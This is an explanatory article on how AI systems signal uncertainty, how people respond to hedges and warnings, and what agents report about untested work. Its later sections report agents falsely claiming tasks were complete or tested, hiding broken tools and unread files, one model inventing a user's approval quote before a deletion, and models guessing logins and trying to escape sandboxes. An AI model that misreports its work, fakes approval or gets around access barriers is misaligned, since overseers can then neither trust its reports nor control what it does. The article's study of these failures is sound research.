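In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained, though, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The nurse's question is a difficult case because a hedged dose, a dose with a number and no dose are each defensible.

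Anthropic's rules put more weight on matching expressed confidence to actual confidence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) treats calibration as part of honesty. Under its rules, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is a weaker demand than Williamson's. Part of the reason, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people will need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential.

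The two companies' rules lead to the same answer for the nurse, since the doubt is real and should change what she does. They could lead to different answers for a film title that a chatbot is 70% sure of. The chatbot could drop the "I think" under OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb if the hedge wouldn't change what the user does. An unhedged answer would convey too much confidence under Anthropic's rule, although the qualifier "where relevant" leaves some room for one.

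### Whether the wording matches the success rate

Both companies describe how they want models to behave, but OpenAI concedes in the new Spec, as KIberblick notes, that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. One way to test how well a model flags unchecked answers is to measure its *linguistic calibration*, which is how closely the strength of its wording matches how often it is right.

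Suppose a chatbot writes "I'm sure" on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, "I think" on 30, of which 18 are right, and "it might be" on 20, of which 6 are right. These answers are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, so the phrases are informative. But a nurse who takes "I think" to mean 90% likely will still trust those answers too much. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Neil Band and colleagues (2024) therefore call a text linguistically calibrated if it enables its readers to make calibrated forecasts about the questions it bears on.

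A developer can try to define the phrases in advance. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) used a scale from "not certain at all" to "completely certain", with a definition for each step, and compared models' choices with their internal confidence. But the definitions are vague. "Somewhat certain" stands for moderate confidence, so the scale ranks answers without giving a success rate for any of them.

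A precise figure, such as a dose of 47.5 mg, also suggests that someone looked it up. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI asked for "over 100" or "100-150" as the number of large animal species lost in the last ice age, and counted an unqualified "127" as a violation. Chatbot readers have little besides such details to judge by. Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, points out that people detect doubt from a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and that AI offers fewer such cues.

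### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A second test compares the flag with what the model does next. If a chatbot states 40% confidence in a dose and then declines to use a working drug reference, either the 40% or the decision is wrong. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for such mismatches and found them in three settings.

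The first was betting. The researchers asked the models how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that puts an event at 80% when the market puts it at 60% should bet that it will happen. In every version of the test, at most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the other side.

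Six of the seven models chose the right side in every trial of a warm-up with a fair coin, so the mismatch wasn't simply an inability to place a bet. But some of it may still come from poor betting, because the coin is a rather easy test. If a model thinks an event is 80% likely and the market price implies a 90% chance, it should bet against the event. A model that confuses "likely" with "underpriced" would bet on the event instead, and a coin with even odds wouldn't expose that confusion.

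The other settings are closer to the ward. Pal and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that would reliably return correct answers, and told them to use it only if unsure. They scored each model from −1 to +1 on how consistently it searched more when its confidence, measured separately, was lower. Most scores were positive but well short of +1. Mistral's score was about zero when the measure was the confidence it stated, and so was Llama's when the measure was token probabilities. In the last setting, the researchers told each model that its answer was incorrect. A consistent model should back down more often on answers it is less sure of. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

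Better calibration did not reliably bring better consistency. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.17 across the tests, although with seven models that figure is very rough. Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods for measuring confidence may miss whatever drives a model's actions, or that the model may have no single, fixed confidence, and they think both explanations are probably partly right. A more encouraging result came when they had the open models add a percentage to their first answers. The models' later reactions to a challenge then fitted their confidence better, by 0.19 on the same scale when confidence came from repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when it came from token probabilities.

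Newer models show a similar gap between confidence and the decision to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. When the penalty for an error is 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode stated an average confidence of 76%, but its decisions matched what the rule required for its stated confidence only 12% of the time. When the researchers applied the rule to its stated confidence for it, its score rose from −0.61 to −0.03, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding had almost no effect. Their stated confidence was also far too high. Even with the rule applied for them, all ten models scored below 0, the score for abstaining every time.

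A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer and report their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence followed these decisions more closely than it followed accuracy. This is compatible with the finding about penalties, because a model can hold back the answers it rates lowest and still hold back far too few. When a chatbot gives a nurse a dose with "90%" confidence, the figure may therefore mainly indicate that the model was willing to commit to that answer.

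*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports an extreme mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy. Language models played a chess variant in which players can secretly make another piece their king. The model studied most closely, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated where it believed the opponent's hidden king was and then moved. Of the 62 captures it made at high stated confidence, one was correct. In a further analysis of 91 captures, it took a piece on a square it had never listed as a candidate 74% of the time. Low confidence was the right response, because no method tested in the paper could reliably locate the hidden king once the rules stopped revealing it. This is one weak model in one chess variant, but it shows how stated confidence can be wrong without anyone noticing. In one game the model put 70% and 20% on two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary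 tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the king.

Some of the missing information exists inside the models. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites work that used models' internal activity to predict whether they needed a tool. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, well above what the models' written reasoning achieved. The paper also cites a finding that search tools inflate models' stated confidence. A developer who wants truthful flags therefore has good reason to take the probability from a separately calibrated score and the list of checks from a log, and to have the model supply only the wording.

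### Why a warning on every answer carries no information

A standing disclaimer is true, cheap and easy to add, but it can't help a user tell one answer from another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. For any warning,

odds that a flagged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged)

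In the earlier calibration example, 30 of the 100 dosing answers were wrong. If the system flags all 100, both shares are 100% and the fraction is 1, so a flagged answer is still 30% likely to be wrong, as it would be if the system flagged answers at random.

If the system flags only the 40 answers with low confidence, it marks 80% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. A wrong answer is therefore about 3.5 times as likely to be flagged as a right one, and a flag raises the odds of an error from 3:7 to 3:2. A nurse with time for 40 checks would catch 24 errors by checking the flagged answers and about 12 by choosing answers at random.

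The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that puts "I think" before everything. Someone who doesn't know that chatbots make mistakes can still learn it from a universal warning, but only once. The warning can also include useful instructions, such as where to find the kidney dose.

Removing the right warnings can therefore make the remaining ones more informative. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, along with "overly declarative phrasing". A caveat is unnecessary in this sense if it appears about as often on right answers as on wrong ones. Choosing which caveats to cut by tone or length alone could remove informative ones too.

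When a chatbot flags only some of its answers, a nurse may take a missing flag to mean that somebody has checked the dose. In the example, six of the 60 unflagged answers are wrong. If the chatbot has a record of its checks, it can prevent this misunderstanding by marking the answers it looked up and naming the source.

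## What do people do with unchecked answers, warnings and "I don't know"?

A flag helps the nurse only if she acts differently because of it. Some researchers ask people how they feel about warnings, wrong answers and "I don't know". Others record whether people accept an answer, reject it or look it up. The two methods often give different results, because people can dislike a reply that helps them and enjoy one that misleads them.

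### How people rate a false answer and no answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies appeared on screen as if a chatbot were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some were correct, some were deliberately false, and some were just "I'm unable to answer that question."

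One group never saw an abstention. The other four saw two or four among the 18 replies, with or without a reason, which was that the system had found too little relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and also rated the accuracy of the correct and false answers.

People were most satisfied with the correct answers, less satisfied with the false ones and least satisfied with the abstentions. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they seem to have valued a definite reply even when they had some doubts about it.

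When two of 18 replies were abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with those abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Even the group that saw two explained abstentions was slightly less satisfied on average across all 18 replies than the group that saw none (3.21 against 3.38). But the five groups did not differ significantly when rating the system as a whole for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. An occasional "I don't know" therefore seems to annoy people at the time without doing much harm to the system's reputation.

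Some people mind abstentions more than others. Nahar and colleagues measured *need for cognitive closure*, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. Participants who scored high on it gave the system that always answered a rating 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes abstained. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. The users who most want a chatbot to stop saying "I don't know" may therefore be the ones its guesses would mislead most often.

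Participants did not rate a system's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes abstained, and those answers were in fact no more accurate. The researchers rotated the abstentions across the questions instead of placing them where the system was likely to be wrong, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group (9 of 18, 8 of 16 or 7 of 14). In the earlier calibration example, by contrast, withholding the 40 least confident answers cut the error rate from 30% to 10%. This experiment can't show whether people would notice an improvement like that.

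Nobody in the study had to act on an answer, either, so the ratings are a poor guide to what people do. They still matter to developers, some of whom train models on similar ratings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI systems that can make things up. In one study, people chose a car using either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. They found the AI tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

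Nahar and colleagues describe another earlier experiment, which used an AI-generated persona, a made-up customer for product designers to question. The persona invented answers to 52% of the questions it had no data to answer. Users accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases, when "I don't know" would have served them better, even if they liked it less.

### Hedges, explanations and sources

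Researchers call accepting a wrong AI answer *over-reliance*. A good flag should reduce over-reliance without making people reject right answers.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 paper by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested how people respond to verbal hedges. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

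Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects than first-person wording, and they were not statistically significant. The difference between the two could be due to chance, even though one effect was clear and the other was not. Still, the results give designers some reason to prefer "I recall 50 mg, but I have not checked that figure" to "there is some uncertainty about this dose".

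Readers tend to overestimate the accuracy of answers that lack a hedge. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers' confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match that internal confidence, information that readers need but ordinary explanations leave out.

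The review finds a similar problem with explanations in general. According to Blanchard and colleagues, an explanation by itself can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. If they are right, the nurse's specific flag is useful mostly because it points her to the leaflet in the box, whereas a paragraph on how kidneys clear the drug could make a wrong dose more convincing.

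General warnings have been the least effective. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, and the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much of its advice they took. In another study, measures such as a general disclaimer made people more sceptical of AI overall but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

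Descriptions of where a system tends to fail did better. In one study of three kinds of task, they helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. A hospital could similarly tell staff that its chatbot is good on common drugs but poor on doses for patients with kidney disease. But Blanchard and colleagues point out that none of the 18 studies compared a riskier topic with a safer one, so nobody has shown that people check more carefully when they know a topic is error-prone.

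### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

A designer who has a confidence score must also decide what to attach it to. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three options in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an AI answer. Four of the AI answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or use a Google search panel beside it before they decided.

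The AI answers were worded the same for everyone. A quarter of the participants saw no indication of uncertainty. Another quarter saw one score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar. A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning in which each step had its own score. The last group saw the text with the less probable words shaded red.

| Where the uncertainty appeared | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong | Participants' final accuracy |
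|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Only the group that saw shaded words reliably changed how often it agreed with the AI, accepting 73% of its answers compared with 67% in the group that saw no uncertainty. This group accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, by about the same amount, possibly because shading a few words makes the others look safe. The shading also came from token probabilities, so a common mistake may get no shading.

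The step-by-step diagram affected how often people checked answers more than how often they agreed with them. People who saw it searched the web on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people who were shown no uncertainty. They also opened fewer links. The paper reports a drop from 56% to 32% of questions, but elsewhere it gives much lower rates for the group with the diagram, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

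This fall in checking may not be a bad thing, because the diagram seems to have helped people choose which answers to check. The group with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong and only 16% of those where it was right. The group without any uncertainty display showed no significant difference of this kind. People with the diagram were about as accurate with less effort, but they still accepted half of the wrong answers, and searching more selectively did not lead them to catch more errors.

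People who saw the diagram or the single score also became less sure of their final answers. Confidence fell from 4.25 out of 5 without a display to 3.96 with the diagram and 4.09 with the single score. Neither group was more accurate, so the displays mostly just made people doubt their choices more. That could still be useful on a ward if a less confident nurse is more likely to ask a colleague, but participants in the experiment had nobody to ask.

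Two features of the study limit how far a designer can generalise from it. The three displays differed in form and in how the researchers calculated the scores, as well as in level of detail, so detail may not explain every difference in the results. The researchers also did not select answers with accurate scores, because they wanted to reproduce current methods, which often give wrong answers high confidence scores. The study may therefore show that people gain little from inaccurate flags without showing how much accurate ones would help.

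### How few studies measure checking

Villavicencio and colleagues logged searches and clicks, which is unusual. In a review of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues separate three things a flag might change: whether a user doubts the answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. All 18 studies examined the decision. By their classification, only six examined checking, two examined doubt, and none examined both.

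Without those measurements, a change in decisions is hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital adds a flag and nurses give fewer wrong doses. They may have looked up the flagged doses and corrected the bad ones, or they may have stopped trusting the chatbot altogether and ignored its correct doses too. The count of wrong doses would look the same, but the hospital would want to keep the flag in the first case and replace it in the second.

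People can also check an answer and still get it wrong. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported verifying information carefully through web search and feeling very confident in the final answers, but got half of the questions right, the score expected from guessing. Counting how often people search therefore overstates how much searching protects them, particularly when they don't know the subject.

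Some systems try to force a check by stopping until a person approves the output. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CoSLR for systematic literature reviews, which summarise all the research on a question. A researcher has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 people rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two gave 4 or 5 out of 5, nineteen gave 1 or 2, and twenty-two gave 3.

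About a third of the users said they might approve a report at the last checkpoint without examining it. This evidence is weak because the question was about trust, and the researchers did not record whether anyone read what they approved. Nobody completed a full review. People who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust it more, so some of the high ratings may reflect general enthusiasm for AI. Several participants asked for more and clearer checkpoints.

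Scientific papers give better evidence that researchers do publish material they haven't checked. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. These were most common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and in papers by small teams of early-career authors. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Looking up a title usually takes less than a minute, so time can't be the only reason people skip the check.

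### False citations in court

Lawyers have a stronger reason to check, and they can look up a case in a legal database. Opposing lawyers will probably do so, and a judge can punish a lawyer who relies on a case that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It covers decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

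Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many involve invented precedents, but the Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. In May 2026, according to Charlotin's entries, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma publicly reprimanded a lawyer over a filing with four made-up cases from ChatGPT, and a federal court in Indiana fined a man without a lawyer $1,000.

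People without lawyers account for most of the American entries. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People who represent themselves may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or may have no good way to look one up. Most lawyers have neither excuse, so their entries show that training, the means to check and the threat of punishment, even together, do not guarantee that a professional will check.

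The count does not measure how often people fail to check. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI text, how many of those their authors checked, or how many false citations have gone unnoticed. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The number of cases also seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, the number is falling because fewer errors reach lawyers, and the fall is not evidence that lawyers check more.

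Delays in finding cases may also explain part of the fall. The database grew by 150 cases, from 2,184 on October 10 to 2,334 on November 23. Since the fourth quarter had only 117 cases by then, at least 33 of the additions must be from earlier quarters. The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

Better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch. A lawyer who finds that a chatbot's first fifty citations are all real will see less reason to look up the next one. The experiments described here can't test this, because they lasted less than half an hour and gave people a large share of wrong answers.

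### The cost in rejected right answers

For members of the public answering medical questions, the best-supported type of warning is a first-person hedge on a particular answer. There is also some support for providing sources and describing where the system fails. There is little support for a general warning, even among medical students. The experiments provide almost no evidence about nurses or pharmacists at work. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs, who would know more about the questions but might have less time to check the answers.

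A flag that makes people more cautious can also make them reject right answers. To compare the two effects, suppose that people accept a share r of right answers and a share w of wrong ones, and that a rejected answer scores 0. If an answer is right with probability p and a wrong one has a penalty of λ, the average score is

p × r − λ(1 − p) × w

A flag that lowers r and w is worth having if

λ(1 − p) × fall in w > p × fall in r

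With the nurse's figures, a 70% chance of being right and a penalty of 4, wrong answers have a weight of 1.2 and right answers 0.7. The hospital can therefore lose up to 1.7 percentage points of accepted right answers for each point of accepted wrong ones it prevents before hedging does more harm than good. If the chatbot is right 97% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.12 points. Hedging every answer becomes harder to justify as a system improves, because there are more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to stop.

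The acceptance rates from Villavicencio and colleagues give a rough idea of the sizes involved. The scores below apply those rates to answers with a 70% chance of being right, leaving out the time that people spent on searching:

| Where the uncertainty appeared | Average score at λ = 1 | Average score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Whole answer | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| Each reasoning step | 0.42 | −0.05 |
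| Each word | 0.45 | −0.07 |

Shading the words scores best when errors do little harm, because it led people to accept more right answers. When errors do a lot of harm, it scores slightly worse than no display, because people also accepted more wrong answers. The single score for the whole answer does worst in both cases. People who saw it rejected 23% of the right answers, compared with 17% without it, but no more of the wrong ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and people might behave differently with a system that is right 70% of the time instead of half the time.

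The differences between displays are also small compared with the effect of people's own judgement. If everyone accepted every answer, the average score at a penalty of 4 would be −0.5. Participants who saw no uncertainty would have scored −0.04, because they used their own knowledge, the links and the search panel to reject nearly half of the wrong answers. A designer may gain more by putting a good reference next to the answer than by improving the warning on it.

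People can also fail to benefit from correct answers that carry no warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary sources of information. Making users more doubtful would not solve that problem and could make it worse.

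In the earlier comparison, a flagged dose was better than silence only if at least 51% of users checked it and each check caught 90% of errors. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study had a search panel on the screen and no patient waiting. Those shown answers with no stated uncertainty searched on a third of the questions, opened links on perhaps half, and still accepted half of the wrong answers. Before relying on flags, a hospital should therefore measure how many flagged doses its own staff look up, how many errors they catch and how many correct doses they discard.

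## What should an agent report about work it could not test?

The nurse's chatbot gives her one dose, which she can look up before she acts. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Suppose the hospital asks one to read 300 drug leaflets and build a dosing table for patients with weak kidneys. When the agent finishes, the pharmacist who ordered the table gets a short message that it is ready.

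### What changes over many steps

Small errors add up. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and the errors are independent, it completes all 20 without a mistake only 67% of the time. If a test after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent fixes those, the figure rises to 96%.

An unchecked early result also becomes a premise for later steps. If the agent misreads a unit in the third leaflet and uses it to convert the rest, the later doses will be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. Such errors can pass from one agent to another. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents (helpers that it gives parts of a task) without verifying them.

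Some steps can't be undone, such as emailing the table to every ward, whereas the pharmacist can still correct a number in a draft. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lists sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that call for extra care.

According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so its final report is often their main account of what it did.

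### False completion claims

An agent makes a *false completion claim* if it says or implies that a task is done or tested when it is not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses nearly the same definition in its audit.

An agent can usually find the evidence against such a claim in its own records. Its tool calls are in the text it is working from, so it can check whether it opened a file or ran a test, whereas the nurse's chatbot may have no way to find out whether 50 mg is right. So even when an agent can't verify its work, it can accurately report which checks it ran.

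Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a developer's program failed because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did.

Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 13% contained three or more. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had done substantial work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so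 the result was missing from the proposed change the developer was waiting for.

Smyth and colleagues measured the same problem with tasks that the agents could have completed. Their *OverclaimBench* asks an agent to review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report how it scoped the review. All the files fit within each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw a single line found only in that file. The table shows five of the 12 models:

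| Model | Read something from every file | Incomplete reviews: admitted the gap | Incomplete reviews: did not mention it | Incomplete reviews: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
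| All 12 models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Together, the models covered every file in 366 reviews and falsely claimed to in another 409. Even if they described every complete review as complete, only 47% of their claims of full coverage were true.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

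These rates are probably higher than in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Requiring agents to use subagents increased the share of complete reviews, but when reviews were incomplete, agents still failed to disclose the gap 83 to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Anthropic reports far lower figures from a classifier that looks for final reports contradicting what the model did. It flagged 0.18% of training episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the records, including a mistaken technical explanation. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites another Anthropic test, in which Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest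 summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Figures from different tests are hard to compare, but newer Claude models do better than older ones on both of Anthropic's measures.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A user with limited time should therefore check the reports of success first.

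### Missing files, broken tools and impossible tasks

Other experiments block the task so the agent can't succeed and should say so. Smyth and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues that used broken tools, missing files and decoy sources. The agents concealed the obstacles and reported success.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simple version of this test. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products normally include to discourage deception,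 so users should see lower rates.

This improvement did not continue steadily in later models. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's tests found it twice as likely to hide coding failures, according to *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026), which relays a report by The New Stack but does not state which model it was compared with.

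An agent that doesn't stop at an obstacle may do something worse than write a false report. Anthropic gave Claude models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. Every model tried to guess the login details in every attempt, and in about 20% of attempts Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacks. Anthropic traced the guessing to training tasks that had rewarded it. In other tests, the model could complete the task only by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off computer it ran on. Some models tried, but none succeeded during the audit.

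### An earlier answer as a premise

An agent's own earlier statements can affect whether it later admits that it doesn't know. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked four open models hard research questions without any evidence and kept the wrong answers. They then asked each question again, with supporting text and the model's own wrong answer in the conversation. The models had no search tool in this part of the study.

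Some of the text was neutral, meaning it was on topic but didn't contain the right answer. With neutral text, Gemma abstained less often when an earlier assistant turn confidently gave an answer ("The answer is...") than when there was no earlier answer, a drop of 31.9 percentage points. Of the 383 questions Gemma had abstained on when it saw no earlier answer, it gave the old wrong answer on 160 when the confident turn was added.

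When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, abstention rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 in Qwen3.5, but hardly changed in Gemma. Replies saying the model could not confirm the answer counted as abstentions. The increases in gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 are the opposite of the confident assistant turn's effect, but wording alone can't explain the difference, because the speaker also changed and the user asked for confirmation.

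Hedging an earlier wrong answer made the models less likely to repeat it. When they gave an answer from neutral text, they repeated the old error 82% of the time if the earlier turn was confident, and 59% if it was "My best guess is..., but I'm not sure." The comparison is rough because it leaves out abstentions, which the hedge also affected. Still, it gives an agent a reason to mark unchecked results in its working notes as well as in its final report.

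Pagadala and colleagues also gave two of the models a search tool and a passage containing the answer. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer. A user who gets an empty reply can't tell whether the evidence was missing or the agent reached its limit. An agent should therefore save enough of its budget to report where it stopped.

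### Ask, stop, assume or finish

An agent that can't check something has four main options, which it can combine. The choice between asking and carrying on follows the same reasoning as the confidence threshold. Asking is better when

chance that the assumption is wrong × cost of acting on it wrongly > cost of asking

Suppose answering an agent's question takes the user three minutes. An agent writing a report is 90% sure that the user wants dates with the day first, and changing them later would take five minutes. Going ahead without asking would lead to half a minute of rework on average, so it shouldn't ask. The same agent is 99% sure that nobody needs some old records it is about to delete, but rebuilding them would take 50 hours. Deleting them without asking would lead to 30 minutes of rework on average, so it should ask, even though it is more confident than it was about the dates.

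*Asking first* is best before an action that is hard to undo, or when an instruction could be read in ways that lead to very different work. OpenAI's 2025 rules give the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it.

*Continuing on a stated assumption* is best when a mistake is easy to reverse and the user will notice it. The agent has to state the assumption where the user will read it. If the agent records the date format it assumed only in a log, the user may not find the mistake until after sending the report to a client, when it will take much more than five minutes to fix.

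Stopping is best when all the remaining work depends on the missing piece, or when the only way to continue is to bypass a barrier such as a login screen. Under OpenAI's rules, if only part of the task is blocked, the model should say explicitly what it can't do and then attempt the rest.

*Finishing with a list of what was not tested* is best when the work is useful as it stands and the user can run the missing tests more easily than the agent can. The pharmacist, for example, could use a table of 290 drugs if the agent listed the ten leaflets it could not open.

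When an action needs the user's approval, software should check that the user gave it. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 had to show explicit approval before a deletion and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but one false approval may destroy data that nobody can recover.

### A test suite that will not run

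Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an invoicing program that rounds discounts wrongly. The agent changes the rounding function and tries to run the test suite, which stops at once because the test database is offline. The agent then runs the new function by itself on the three invoices in the bug report, and all three totals are right. It could write either of these reports:

| Report | Text |
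|---|---|
| Bad | "Fixed the rounding bug in discounts. All invoice totals are now correct, and the change is ready to merge." |
| Good | "I changed the rounding function, but I could not run the test suite because the test database is offline. I ran the function by itself on the three invoices in your bug report, and the totals were right. I have not tested refunds or foreign currencies, which use the same function. Please start the database and run the full suite before you merge." |

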